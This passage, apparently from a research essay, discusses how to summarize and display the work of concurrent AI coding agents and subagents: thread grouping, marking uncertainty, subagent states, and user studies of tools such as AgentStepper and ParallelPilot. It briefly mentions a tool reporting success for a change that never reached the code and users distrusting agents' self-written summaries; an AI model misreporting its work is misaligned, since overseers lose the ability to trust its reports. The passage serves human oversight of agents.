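| Digression | A separate purpose, but a person or thing in common | "By the way", "speaking of" | Asking the report's recipient about lunch |

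A flashback serves the same larger purpose as the work it interrupts, so a summary can usually keep the two in one thread. A digression belongs in a separate thread, even though software that groups by content could merge it with the work it interrupts because they share a name.

Other phrases signal a return, including "anyway" and "now back to", but some are ambiguous. After several interruptions, "but anyway" signals a return to something earlier without identifying it, and "now" can introduce either a new subject or an old one. Speakers can also change their tone or look at someone else, but a written summary lacks these cues, so it should name the task, as in "returned to the report".

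The theory also suggests a useful rule, that a pronoun in a summary should never refer to something in another thread. During a true interruption, a speaker can't use "it" or "them" for something in the interrupted conversation, except by pointing at it. Both false links in the invented two-step summary, "removed *its* old copies" and "sent the report for *it*", depend on pronouns that refer to another thread. A summarizer that followed the rule could not have written either phrase. It could still have put the report and the deletion in the same sentence, so the rule would remove only the most explicit kind of false link.

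The stack fits detours better than background processes. The meeting goes on top at event 6 and comes off before event 7. The backup fits less well because work on the report resumes at event 3 while the backup is still running, and in Grosz and Sidner's account a segment normally comes off the stack only when its purpose is complete. A later mention of the backup is more like what they call a semantic return, in which people take up a subject that has already left the stack and have to reintroduce it by name. A narrative should therefore use "the backup finished" instead of "it finished".

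A narrative doesn't have to follow every switch in the log. The version above covers the start of the backup and its deletion in one sentence that begins with "meanwhile". But with 20 subagents, even a careful writer would need so many transitions like this that a list of threads would be easier to read.

### Showing doubt

All four versions assume that the software knows which thread each action belongs to. If it doesn't, the summary can say so. Suppose the log doesn't show which email the person sent at event 9, and the software can't tell whether the meeting had anything to do with the report:

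- **Sales report:** corrected, saved, attached to an email and closed (events 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, which all involve the same file)
- **Probably the sales report:** sent an email (event 9, soon after attaching the report)
- **Backup:** deleted old archive copies and finished (events 2, 4 and 8, which have the same process number)
- **Unassigned:** accepted a meeting invitation (event 6)

The word "probably" marks the email's assignment as an inference, and the note in brackets gives the evidence, so a reader can judge whether that evidence is good enough. Leaving the meeting unassigned is more cautious than listing it as a separate task, which would imply that it was unrelated to the report.

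The event numbers make these lines nearly as easy to check as contiguous steps, because readers can open the actions behind a line even if those actions are scattered. Every event appears exactly once, including the unassigned one, so readers can count all ten events and see that none is missing. For a longer log, the software could count the events and display the total.

Developers seem to want accounts based on observable actions. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering*, 12 experienced users of coding agents preferred such accounts and questioned the reliability of summaries that agents write themselves. In VibeTrace, selecting a card or an action opens the matching part of the conversation and execution record. ParallelPilot keeps three versions of each session: a brief summary for tracking progress, a longer account of changes and decisions, and the raw records.

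A display can also use line and shade to show uncertainty. *Project Progress Desk* (2026) describes a desktop overview of many coding projects, in which agents submit a short receipt for each result. A dashed outline marks a result with no receipt yet, and a lighter shade marks earlier estimates of progress. The same styles could distinguish an inferred grouping from a recorded one.

The state of a task can be as uncertain as its membership. In the Claude Code logs, the informal analysis measured 8,757 gaps between consecutive entries from subagents. The median was 2.7 seconds, but ten gaps were longer than five minutes and the longest was just over ten. A display that declared a subagent dead after five minutes of silence would have been wrong ten times. The analysis recommends three states instead:

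- finished, if the parent's log contains the subagent's result
- working, if there is no result and the parent session is still running
- abandoned, if there is no result and the parent session has stopped

It found matching calls in the parent's log for 30 of the 32 subagents it checked. For the other two, it recommends showing the completion time as unknown rather than implying that the subagent never finished.

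Marks of doubt may not make readers more careful, though. People using the redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested were more confident when they missed an error. The display had icons for "unknown" and "contradicted" as well as links between the text and the screenshots. The study tested all the changes together, so the icons may have helped a little while something else raised people's confidence.

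### Interfaces for several agents at once

Current products mostly organize concurrent work by session or agent, which is easy because their logs already contain the identifiers. Claude Code's agent view, still in preview, gives each background session one row. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, the rows are in groups such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", so the screen emphasizes each session's state over the order of events. A small language model writes a one-line summary at the end of each turn. You can open a panel with the session's latest output or question, or enter the full conversation, where Claude posts a short recap of what you missed.

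Each prompt you type into agent view starts a new session, which encourages you to keep tasks separate. But subagents don't get their own rows. If one subagent in a session is checking the sales report and another is investigating the backup, a single row has to cover both, so the summary could still wrongly merge them.

OpenClaw, another program for running agents, does list subagents. Its *Sub-agents* page describes a panel that divides them into "Running" and "Finished". Selecting one opens its view-only transcript beside the parent conversation, so you can compare what the subagent did with how the parent interpreted it. These two pages are product guides and offer no evidence that the layouts help people understand concurrent work.

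AgentGUI shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office, with any subagents as small figures beside it. Each desk has several views of the agent's run, including a timeline of how long the agent spent on each part. In a user study by Zhao and colleagues, eight participants answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer, and they were faster with AgentGUI. Questions about where the time went took 59 seconds less on average, which is modest support for showing a time axis. But participants studied one run at a time, so the results don't show whether the office view helps anyone follow several agents.

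AgentStepper, a debugger for coding agents, shows a run in two columns, both in time order (Hutter and Pradel, 2026). One contains the exchanges between the agent's program and the language model, and the other contains the exchanges between the program and its tools. The columns separate kinds of communication that usually serve the same task, so they are not parallel threads, although the layout resembles them.

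Twelve people took part in the AgentStepper study, half with the debugger and half with raw logs. Both groups scored almost the same on questions about what an agent had done, with 67% for the debugger and 64% for raw logs. The difference was much larger in finding bugs, where people succeeded in six of ten attempts with the debugger and two of twelve without. Hutter and Pradel credit the one-sentence summaries of events and the record of code changes, and don't attribute the improvement to the columns. These summaries and records revealed, for example, that a change had never reached the code even though the tool had reported success.

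The best evidence from tasks run concurrently comes from ParallelPilot. Its dashboard has a row for each agent's window and columns for tasks that are done, running or next. Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to complete six coding tasks with the tool, and 20 minutes for six tasks in another project without it. Each project included two tasks that changed the same file and two in which one depended on the other, so the test included threads that affected each other. With ParallelPilot, the developers finished an average of 5.7 tasks, compared with 4.2 without it, and used about one more agent at a time.

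Long and colleagues tested the dashboard together with the planning tool and the session summaries, so they can't say how much the layout contributed. They measured how much work people completed but didn't measure whether people could explain it afterwards. The developers found it easier to keep track of the agents, but didn't feel significantly more in control of them or more successful at redirecting them. Long and colleagues conclude that an overview should give quick access to the underlying code and records, because knowing how far an agent has got isn't enough to judge or correct its work.
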